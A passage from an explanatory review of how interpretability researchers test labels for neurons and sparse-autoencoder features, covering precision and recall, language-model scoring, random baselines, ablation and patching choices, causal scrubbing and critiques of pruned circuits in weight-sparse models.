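A test balanced by concept uses equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept. Unit A fires on 90% of the tokens with the concept and stays silent on 98% of those without it, so its accuracy on this test is 94%. But the full text has 10,000 tokens with the concept and 990,000 without it. There, the unit fires correctly on 9,000 tokens and falsely on 19,800, so only 31% of its firings fit the label.

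Many polysemantic neurons would look like Unit A. If a neuron fires for the labelled concept and for two others that are equally common, about a third of its firings will fit the label. The rest will barely affect the result of a test balanced by concept, because the other two concepts are almost absent from a random sample of text.

A test balanced by firing uses equal numbers of tokens where the unit is active and where it is silent, and measures how often the label correctly predicts whether the unit is active. All of Unit B's firings contain the concept, so the label is right about all of them. Of the 999,000 tokens where the unit is silent, only 9,000 contain the concept, so the label is right about 99.1% of those. The average is 99.5%, even though the unit is silent on nine tenths of the tokens that contain the concept. If such a test uses ten silent tokens per unit, there is a 91%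 chance that none of them contains the concept, in which case the label gets a perfect score.

Unit B's label is too broad. The label "double-quoted string" would do just as well for a unit that fires only on file names in double quotes. Each balanced test detects the error that the other misses, so a researcher who runs only one may draw the wrong conclusion even from a very large sample.

The same unit can show low precision or low recall depending on the activation threshold above which it counts as firing. A low threshold includes weak activations unrelated to the description, which reduces precision, as with the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues. A high threshold excludes weak activations that do match the description, which reduces recall. A precision figure therefore means little without its threshold and the recall at that threshold.

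### Scores from a language model

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of units by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a three-step method in which GPT-4 both writes the labels and tests them.

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activations, and writes a short description.
2. Given only the description, GPT-4 simulates the neuron by predicting its activation at each token of an excerpt.
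3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the actual activations a.

For n tokens with averages s̄ and ā and standard deviations σ_s and σ_a, the correlation is

r = Σ (s_i − s̄)(a_i − ā) / (n σ_s σ_a)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activity, and 0 means they have no linear relationship to it. OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and the vast majority scored poorly.

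Even a high score can hide a wrong label, because half of the ten test excerpts are ones that strongly activate the neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The error appears only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is

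1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the wrong label gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each in a sentence, to see whether the neuron fired. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron did fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether it fitted the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. On average the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and only 50% of their firings fitted. (In the terms defined above, recall was 0.64 and precision 0.50. Huang and colleagues use the two names the other way round because they treat the label as the prediction, and Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the literature uses both conventions.)

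One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about a music class every Wednesday and on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday". Another, labeled "years, specifically four-digit years", fired on 1959 and on a sentence about revamping a website, but not on 2003.

The audit may be too harsh because it counted any activation above zero as firing, however weak. A higher threshold would probably have raised precision. Huang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a neuron's simulation score and its audit result, but all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect. Even so, these were the best-scoring 0.6% of the neurons, and half of their firings did not fit their descriptions.

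Some labels are too vague to test conclusively. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". The description "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include cheese, and "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium for explanations. The quote-type unit shows the advantage, because Python's grammar determines the answer in every doubtful case.

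#### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that take less. In detection, the judge is given the label and identifies which of several passages contain what it describes. In fuzzing, some tokens in a passage are marked, and the judge determines whether they fit the label. Fuzzing can therefore catch an error that detection can miss, where the label fits the passage but the unit fires on a word the label doesn't describe.

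The headline scores of Tigges and colleagues and of *Sparse Transformer* both come from detection tests that compare passages where a neuron fires with random passages or ones where it doesn't fire. These tests would reveal a neuron like Unit A, because the judge would see firings that don't fit the label. But they only lightly penalize labels that are too broad, as the Colorado example showed, so they give much more information about precision than about recall.

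Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Pipeline choices dominate the variance in autointerpretability scores, according to the subtitle of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). "Detection" can also refer to different quantities. *Sparse Transformer* reports the share of correct guesses, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* defines the detection score as an AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a random active passage above a random silent one.

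### Checking the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which measures score a correct label higher than an obviously worse one. They start with a neuron whose concept is known and a list of the inputs that contain that concept, then change the list in two ways. The missing labels test removes half of the entries at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds as many wrong entries as there were correct ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change.

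Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 10,000 tokens out of a million that contain its concept. If its description is changed to also cover 10,000 random other tokens, F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. But in a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing tokens, accuracy falls only from 100% to about 99.5%. This drop in accuracy is even smaller for rarer concepts if the description still covers twice as many tokens as it should.

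Oikarinen and colleagues applied the tests to 18 measures, using vision and language models. The table gives the share of neurons whose score fell noticeably, with the measures renamed to match the definitions of precision and recall above.

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy, balanced by firing | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Accuracy, balanced by concept | 64.2% | 99.5% |
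| Correlation, half the sample from top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five measures passed: F1, correlation on a random sample, cosine similarity, AUPRC (a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds) and IoU. IoU is the number of tokens where the unit fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. It ranks labels in the same order as F1 because F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU).

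Precision alone failed the extra labels test completely. Yet perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label, showing people a unit's top examples and asking whether the label fits, measures only precision. If a unit fires only on cats and dogs, every top example fits both "pet" and "animal".

The two correlation rows use the same formula on different samples. Taking half the examples from the top activations, as simulation scoring does, can make a sound measure unreliable. Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed this on neurons whose correct label they knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They scored every pairing of neuron and label and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On this test, where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 with random samples and 0.66 when half the examples came from the top activations.

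Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing these tests is a minimum requirement. The measures that pass also need more data, because a concept that occurs once in a thousand tokens will appear only about once in a random sample of a thousand. It is more efficient to estimate precision from a random sample of the unit's firings and recall from a random sample of the concept's occurrences. For Unit A, 100 tokens of each kind would give both figures to within about ten percentage points. Sampling the concept's occurrences requires a way to find them that doesn't depend on the unit. This is easy for quoted strings, which Python's grammar defines, but much harder for a concept such as sarcasm.

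### What noise would score

A good score also needs a baseline. Huang and colleagues got an average F1 of 0.56 when they paired labels with their own neurons and zero when they paired them with random ones, so the labels did contain information about their neurons. The advantage was smaller when a probe could combine several neurons. The probe reached 0.69 with 16 random neurons and 0.73 with the 16 whose labels were closest to the one being tested. A probe can detect a concept almost as well from a group of random neurons as from a group chosen for that concept, which is a reason to score single units without a probe.

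A different control is to apply the whole procedure to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made a random version of each by replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. Then they trained an SAE on the residual stream of each version and gave the features fuzzing scores. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smaller models, the trained version scored higher, as Bricken and colleagues had found for a one-layer model.

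The features of the random networks had some meaning. Even random weights turn the same token into much the same vector each time, so an SAE can find features that fire on one particular token, and a judge can describe these easily. When every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, the scores fell to about chance.

Heap and colleagues could still tell the trained network from the random ones by how many different tokens activated a feature. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if all of a feature's activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in the random ones. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature fires, but a separate check is needed to show that the feature depends on anything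 the network learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version had fixed random output directions, and another had fixed random input weights. A third let the output directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The scores were also close for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

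The third baseline is only partly random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. This leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where most directions are nearly at right angles to one another. The versions with fixed weights also continued to train their other parts. Even so, the results show that an SAE can score near 0.9 without having found the model's own features.

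Korznikov and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE accounted for 71% of the variance in the data. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

These experiments test SAE features, but researchers score neurons with the same methods. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline for ordinary neurons. The main results on sparse models lack equivalent controls. *Sparse Transformer* compares its neurons with chance and with dense models, but not with random directions or with an untrained network that has the same limit on active neurons. Gao and colleagues make neither of the last two comparisons.

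An untrained network would be an especially informative control for a weight-sparse model, because sparse connections alone can make units look selective. In a model with 2,048 channels and one weight in a thousand nonzero, a token's embedding writes to about two channels. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each channel receives input from about two of them. Ignoring attention, a neuron in the first layer that reads four channels would respond to only about eight tokens, even if every weight were random. A judge could describe such a neuron fairly well by listing the tokens. Random weights much less plausibly explain 10.attn.resid_delta.83, which keeps its sign throughout a string whatever words the string contains.

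## Whether the model uses the unit as the description says

A neuron in a network with random weights can have an accurate description and still do nothing useful, because no later part of the network has learned to use its output. Description scores can't detect this, since they only compare a unit's activity with its description. To find out whether a model uses a unit as described, researchers have to change the unit's activity and see which predictions change.

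### Selective units and important units

An early test of this kind gave a discouraging result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit in several image classifiers preferred one class of image. If μ_max is a unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others, then

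selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 8 on the class that activates it most and 2 on the other classes has a selectivity of 0.6. The researchers then set each unit to zero and measured the damage. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less harm than removing an unselective one.

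*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing average accuracy. The network it studied sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

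For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest change will be fairly big even by chance, but in the examples Zhou and colleagues show, the affected classes match what the unit responds to. A unit's selectivity also predicted how much accuracy fell on its worst-affected class, but not how much overall accuracy fell. Testing a label therefore requires measuring the effect on predictions for which the concept matters.

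*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) raises a different objection, that ablating a unit in a trained network shows whether that network came to depend on the unit, but not whether it could have done as well without selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) therefore penalised selectivity during training. The objection matters to explaining why networks develop selective units, but the right thing to measure when checking a label on an existing model is what that model depends on.

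Results from later experiments on language models are mostly consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons most selective for particular tasks in six models. Removing neurons for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested a finer distinction, between two senses of the same word. Ablating GPT-2 neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences using that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences using the other.

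There are exceptions. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found that removing neurons selective for a sentence's agent, the one who performs the action, improved the largest model's score at identifying agents by 14.4%. However, the researchers trained the model further after removing the neurons, so it could have learned the task another way.

### What to put in the unit's place

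The result of an intervention depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Zero is a natural choice for a unit that is often at zero. Zeroing the nearly constant query in the string-closing circuit did more harm than freezing it, but Morcos and colleagues found that in their image models, replacing a unit's activation with its mean did more harm than zeroing it. This may be because a selective unit with a ReLU is at zero on most images, which makes the mean a less natural value for it.

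*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation preserves whatever is constant about a unit. Mean ablation can therefore miss a unit that the model depends on at a steady level. The mean can also be a value that the unit never takes. Suppose a unit is at 10 on one token in ten and at 0 on the rest, and a later neuron fires whenever the unit is above 5. The mean is 1, so under mean ablation the later neuron never fires. Resample ablation instead copies the unit's activation from a randomly chosen text, so the later neuron fires on a random tenth of the tokens.

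The choice of ablation method can change a study's conclusion. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared circuits in a dense vision transformer with circuits in copies that had lost 70% or 90% of their weights. Under mean ablation, circuits in the copy that had lost 90% needed 1.46 percentage points more of the network's nodes than the dense circuits did. Under resample ablation, the measured difference was 0.18 points, and the true difference could easily be zero. Circuits in the copy that had lost 70% were larger than the dense circuits under both methods.

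Activation patching is more targeted because it changes only what differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying activations from one run to the other shows which parts of the model process the landmark, without affecting the parts that detect English or predict that a place name comes next.

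Patching misses whatever the two prompts have in common. In one version of Gao and colleagues' variable-type task, the variable's name changes between pairs of prompts but is the same within each pair, so patching can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments, they also found that circuits could score well under patching and still be unsatisfying to read, which is one reason they prefer mean ablation.

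The direction of the patch matters too. A researcher can copy an activation from the altered run into the original to see whether the right answer disappears, or from the original into the altered run to see whether it comes back.

| | Either channel is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil one channel in the original run | No change | Answer lost |
| Restore one channel in the altered run | Answer restored | No change |

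When either of two channels is enough to produce a decision, a researcher who only ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that patching in a unit can switch a decision even when no single ablation does.

For a label, this pattern means that the model uses the unit but doesn't rely on it alone. Partial versions of the pattern are common. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied GPT-2 on a task whose answer is a person's name, and ablated SAE features that each stand for one name. Removing a feature reduced the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.67 when that feature's name was the answer, and hardly at all otherwise. The preference averaged 3.71 before any features were removed, and the model was still right 98.4% of the time with five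 of them removed.

Ablation can also underestimate a unit's contribution because other parts of the model compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this self-repair. According to a figure that Heimersheim and Nanda cite from that paper, the other parts replace about 70% of the lost contribution. If so, removing a component that adds 1 to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 0.3.

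### Effects that cancel

Removing several units at once creates another problem. Suppose the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2. One unit contributes +3 to this margin, another −3, and the rest of the model +2.

| Nodes removed | Margin for the right answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Both | 2 |
| Only the +3 node | −1 |
| Only the −3 node | 5 |

Removing the first node alone makes the model give the wrong answer, and removing the second alone makes it much more confident. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that deletes everything outside a proposed circuit would class both as irrelevant and badly mislead someone who wanted to label the first node.

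Some nodes push against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently worsen performance, and warn that a circuit can appear complete if it includes half of the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, circuits of 20 neurons reproduced on average 101% of the original probability. A circuit can exceed 100% when the neurons it leaves out would, on balance, have made the answer less likely.

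Cancellation becomes a more serious problem when an optimiser chooses which nodes to remove. Thirty nodes can be kept or removed in about a billion combinations, each of which shifts the output differently. The optimiser may find a combination that produces the desired answers by removing the right mix of positive and negative contributions, even if the intact model reaches those answers in another way or never gives them.

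### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test in 2022. Researchers state what each part of a model is supposed to represent, then make every replacement of activations that should be harmless if this explanation is correct. For example, if a node is supposed to record only whether the first number in a list is above 3, replacing its activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) should be harmless, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. Any node considered irrelevant under the explanation can take its activation from a random input. The algorithm makes these replacements throughout the network at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

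Redwood applied this to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. An explanation of its three main attention heads preserved up to 88% of performance, but a more detailed version preserved only 72%. For induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the usual simple explanation preserved 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by allowing information to take more routes.

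Even this test can miss the cancelling pair, because the published algorithm takes all the irrelevant inputs to a given node from the same random text. If the second node always cancels what the first writes, their sum stays at zero on that text as well. Taking the two nodes' values from different texts would reveal the cancellation. Redwood also points out that causal scrubbing cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. On tidy code, for example, the method could not distinguish a channel for nesting depth from one for the share of opening brackets.

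One author later wrote that the method had produced mainly negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. The author thinks other researchers rarely use it partly because it correctly shows that their explanations are bad. A reply to this review mentions explanations of very small models, such as ones that do modular arithmetic, that held up well.

### The checks on the weight-sparse circuits

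When Gao and colleagues kept only the circuit, the model still performed well, but this was by design, because their pruning method searches for circuits that pass this test. Performance fell severely when they removed only the circuit. This result is more informative because the pruning method did not optimise for it, and it makes it unlikely that the model has another complete way of doing the task. However, the removal test applies to the circuit as a whole, and a circuit can be necessary even if the labels on some of its nodes are wrong.

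They also tested whether the nodes work as yes-or-no signals by replacing each node's activation with one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold. They adjusted the values to preserve performance. This worked for some tasks but not others. It tended to work better in larger models with the same number of nonzero weights, although the results were noisy. Adding nonzero weights at a fixed model size also helped, even though it makes circuits larger.

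A node that fails this test can still be understandable. According to Gao and colleagues, one node in the bracket-counting circuit has one level for tokens outside a list, another for tokens in a flat list and a third for tokens in a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, so later tokens get more attention.

The circuits do not fully pass either part of causal scrubbing. The first part requires any two activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. If the quote-type channel is at 0.8 in one double-quoted string and 1.5 in another, swapping the two values should not harm performance. In the results with two values, this kind of replacement worked only for some tasks. In the second part, every node outside the circuit takes its value from random text. In early results, Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass than mean ablation.

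They argue that mean ablation is still good enough. It can put a network in an unnatural state, but such a state should harm performance much more often than it helps, so mean ablation would tend to make circuits look worse than they are. This argument is reasonable for one ablation chosen in advance, but less convincing for the result of a search, because the search can find the unusual ablations that help.

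### Circuits that exist only after pruning

In February 2026, Drori trained weight-sparse models on short English stories and pruned them for three tasks. The earlier finding of smaller circuits mostly replicated, and the circuits looked interpretable, but several tests showed that they could misrepresent the original model.

A small circuit with a low loss is not enough to show that the original model contains the mechanism. The clearest evidence for this comes from a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and has to continue with "she", or with "he" after a man's name. Drori changed the right answers to "when" for women and "is" for men. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the method does favour real behaviour.

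Gao and colleagues' second check would rule out the nonsense circuit, because the intact model doesn't give the nonsense answers and so can't lose the ability to give them when the circuit is removed. The check is less useful when pruning finds the wrong mechanism for a task the model can do.

In the ordinary pronoun task, Drori found that one attention head in the original model attends back to the name, while the same head in the pruned model spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. The pruned model still gets the right answer because its remaining value channels are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so an even average carries the name's gender. A person who examined only the pruned circuit would miss that the original head attends specifically to the name.

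Some nodes also change meaning. Drori gives three examples.

- One node is negative on women's names in the pruned model but positive on men's names in the original. It is higher for men in both cases, so a later node could still tell the two apart, but the label "woman's name" would fit only the pruned model.
- Another node's activity at the end of a prompt depends on the gender of the first person named, but only in the pruned model.
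- A third separates questions from statements after pruning. In the original model, its activity at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question.

These cases matter more for labels than the nonsense task does. In the last two, a researcher could name a concept, confirm it on many prompts and show that the circuit uses it, and the label would still be wrong for the model the circuit is supposed to explain.

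#### Prompts that separate two rules

The other test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him", meaning Leo. All the prompts used for pruning named one man and one woman. Matching the first person's gender gives the right answer on these prompts, and so does choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. After "when Rita was at the store, Mia urged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

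The full model was right on 89% of the mixed prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits assigned almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, as expected from the second rule, but others did much better. The same model, task and settings therefore produced circuits that behave in opposite ways on new prompts, and the pruning loss did not show which were right.

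#### The part played by layer normalisation

Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before it enters a block. Pruning removes many contributions to the stream and so reduces its size, which means the division enlarges the contributions that remain.

Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 0.3 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 3, and the stream has length 30. That direction then makes up a tenth of the stream. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes, their total is 0.6. But if the stream's length also falls to 6, that direction still makes up a tenth of it. The final scores then favour the right answer as strongly as before, so the two nodes appear to have the same effect as all ten.

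Drori blocked this by recording the divisors from the original model and using them in the pruned one. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss. They did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. Freezing the divisors therefore removes one way for a circuit to look better than it is, but it doesn't make the circuits reliable. Drori cautions that good pruning settings were searched for separately in each case, so luck in the search may have affected some of these comparisons.

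Rescaling the final scores, as Gao and colleagues' method does, is a similar loophole because it can turn a weak preference for the right answer into a confident one. Freezing the divisors would not prevent this.

### How far the criticism reaches

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. A weight-sparse model could have readable units even if pruning misrepresents them. But the main numerical evidence for such models is that their circuits are smaller, and that result depends on pruning. Drori suggests repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models with a more faithful method.

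Unlike Gao and colleagues, Drori used zero ablation, because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. Zero ablation probably also shrinks the stream more, since it removes each node's average contribution. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. Drori's results therefore don't show how often the published Python circuits have the same faults. Gao and colleagues also confirmed two failures that their bracket-counting explanation predicted, which is better evidence than a low loss on the prompts used for pruning.

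A commenter on Drori's post who works on decomposing models' weights had seen similar behaviour and attributes it to cancellation. The commenter suspects that circuits made of ordinary neurons may be affected, but had not checked. The commenter proposes ablating random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes instead of always ablating all of them. In the example with +3 and −3, removing each node with probability one half would remove exactly one of them half of the time. The margin would then be −1 or 5 instead of 2, so an explanation that calls both nodes irrelevant would fail.

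A stricter version lets an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage, in this case the +3 node alone. Without limits, the adversary could exploit random noise to break a correct circuit. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one pattern of ablations for a whole batch of texts, so it can't tailor the pattern to each text.

### When two circuits count as the same

Even a faithful circuit does not determine how to describe the mechanism. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they knew which tasks were basic and which combined several rules. They compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero.

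To compare attention heads, they listed the ten most heavily used heads in each circuit and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.666, which corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had the same score, and the program broke these ties by taking the heads in numerical order, so both lists tended to fill with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the models or the circuits, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

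They also compared groups of connections, defined by layer and by the kinds of component they join. The overlap was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. Two models could carry out the same steps in different layers, so this low overlap doesn't prove that they work differently. Low overlap between individual heads is even weaker evidence of a difference, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which kind of circuit they extracted, how they chose its parts and broke ties, and the overlap for a random baseline.

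One of Sheng and Fu's results is a good example of how to test units. In the sparse model, they ablated the nodes that a combined task used but its basic tasks did not. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the basic tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. The ablation therefore impaired the full network only on the tasks expected from the description of the nodes. However, when they removed smaller sets of these nodes and compared them with similar nodes from the rest of the circuit, the effect was specific for some tasks and not for others.

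### Testing a label in the unmodified model

Pruning can be a good way to find candidate units, but it should not supply their labels. A researcher should label each unit from its activity in the unmodified model, on text not used in the pruning, and then intervene in that same model. For residual channel 83, which holds the quote type, this labeling is largely done, since Gao and colleagues displayed the channel's activity on general Python code.

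1. On a line with a double-quoted string, replace only the layer 10 attention block's write to channel 83 with its value from the single-quoted version. The model should now prefer `')` to `")`.
2. Look at the scores of the two tokens separately. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the difference between two scores can also change when a patch simply damages the model. The score of `')` should rise, instead of `")` merely losing its lead.
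3. Check the predictions inside the string and elsewhere in the file. If the patch mainly changes which words the model expects, the channel may be a signal of something that goes with the quote type, such as English prose.
4. Repeat the test on strings of different lengths, with mean and resample ablation as well as patching.
5. As a control, do the same to other active channels in the same layer whose values vary about as much.

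Success in these tests would support the third claim, that the rest of the model uses the unit as a signal of the concept. The fourth claim, exclusivity, needs a further comparison. This means finding other channels that hold the quote type after layer 10, then ablating channel 83 alone, each of the others alone, and all of them together. If the model fails to close strings correctly only when all of them are ablated, channel 83 is one of several copies. If ablating channel 83 alone makes the model guess, and ablating each of the others alone does little, channel 83 is close to being the only one the model uses.

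## How many units pass, and what counts as one concept

Even if residual channel 83 passed every test, it would be one hand-picked channel out of 2,048. To estimate how many units match concepts, researchers have to draw units at random and test them all the same way. They also have to decide what counts as one concept, and for some units that decision determines whether they pass.

### Units drawn at random

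Gao and colleagues believe that researchers can generally relate nodes to natural concepts. They base this on randomly drawn reads of the residual stream, which they call "somewhat interpretable", but they show only four. For each, they give three code excerpts from near the bottom of the node's range and three from near the top. Four nodes are too few to estimate what share of all nodes is readable. Even if only half were, one in sixteen random draws of four nodes would contain only readable ones.

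Gao and colleagues left dead nodes out of their sample. This is reasonable, since a node that does nothing has no meaning to find, but it raises the percentage of readable nodes. If 400 of 1,000 nodes are dead and 300 of the rest are readable, the readable share is 50% of the live nodes but 30% of all nodes.

The minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron may have the opposite effect on samples of neurons. Gao and colleagues suspect that this training rule keeps some useless neurons alive. Such a neuron may respond to unrelated pieces of text, so a rater would call it polysemantic even though the model doesn't need it. Weighting each unit in the average by how much the loss rises when it is removed could reduce this problem. The rule also made predictions worse, and Gao and colleagues aren't sure they would use it again.

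Other kinds of model have clearer figures. *Sparse Transformer* checked 20 randomly drawn neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept for each, and Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in ordinary models have one main job. Gao and colleagues give no comparable rate for weight-sparse models. Lin and colleagues have since published automatic labels for every MLP neuron and residual channel in the released model, but warn that nobody has fully validated this work.

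### Testing one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) studies a larger random sample of single weights, rather than units, from weight-sparse models. It tests whether a short rule can predict where in a text a weight matters, using the following procedure for each weight.

1. They set the weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text and measured how much its prediction changed at each token.
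2. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, read the places that made up 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side. It then wrote a rule in the form of a short Python function. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is `import` or `from`. Each weight got 100 candidate rules.
3. For each rule, they ran the model with the weight restored only where the rule holds, and again with the weight restored only where it doesn't hold.

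This gives four losses. Let L_0 be the loss of the intact model, L_without the loss with the weight removed everywhere, L_rule the loss with the weight restored where the rule holds, and L_rest the loss with the weight restored everywhere else. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_0) / (L_without − L_0)

inverse = 1 − (L_rest − L_0) / (L_without − L_0)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

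Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, an increase of 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule holds brings the loss down to 2.3402, recovery is 1 − 0.0002/0.0010 = 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down to 2.3409, inverse is 1 − 0.0009/0.0010 = 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.8) and 1 − inverse (0.9), which is 0.8.

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds on no more than half of all tokens. Without this limit, a rule that held on every token would get a perfect score. A rule that held on a random 40% of tokens would recover about 40% of the effect and score about 0.4, so under the limit random rules should average no more than 0.5.

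A rule can still score well when it is much too broad. Suppose a weight matters only on `import` and `from`, and the rule is "the token is a word", which holds on 45% of tokens. Restoring the weight on every word brings back its whole effect, and restoring it everywhere else brings back none, so the score is 1. The inverse is meant to catch overly broad rules, but it adds no information if the weight's effects at different tokens are independent, because it then equals 1 minus recovery. In the published examples, the two do add up to about 1. A high score therefore shows that the weight matters almost only where the rule holds, but not that it matters everywhere the rule holds. In terms of the claims about units, it supports specificity but not sensitivity. Most of the published rules are narrow, such as short lists of tokens, so this may not have inflated the results much.

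### The share of weights that pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared four models. The first is OpenAI's sparse Python model, which they tested on CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code, because OpenAI has not released the training text. The second and third, from Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, are a sparse model and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on short English stories. The fourth is Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. All the percentages below exclude weights that are exactly zero.

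| Model | Same text as the rule | One new text | Robust over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
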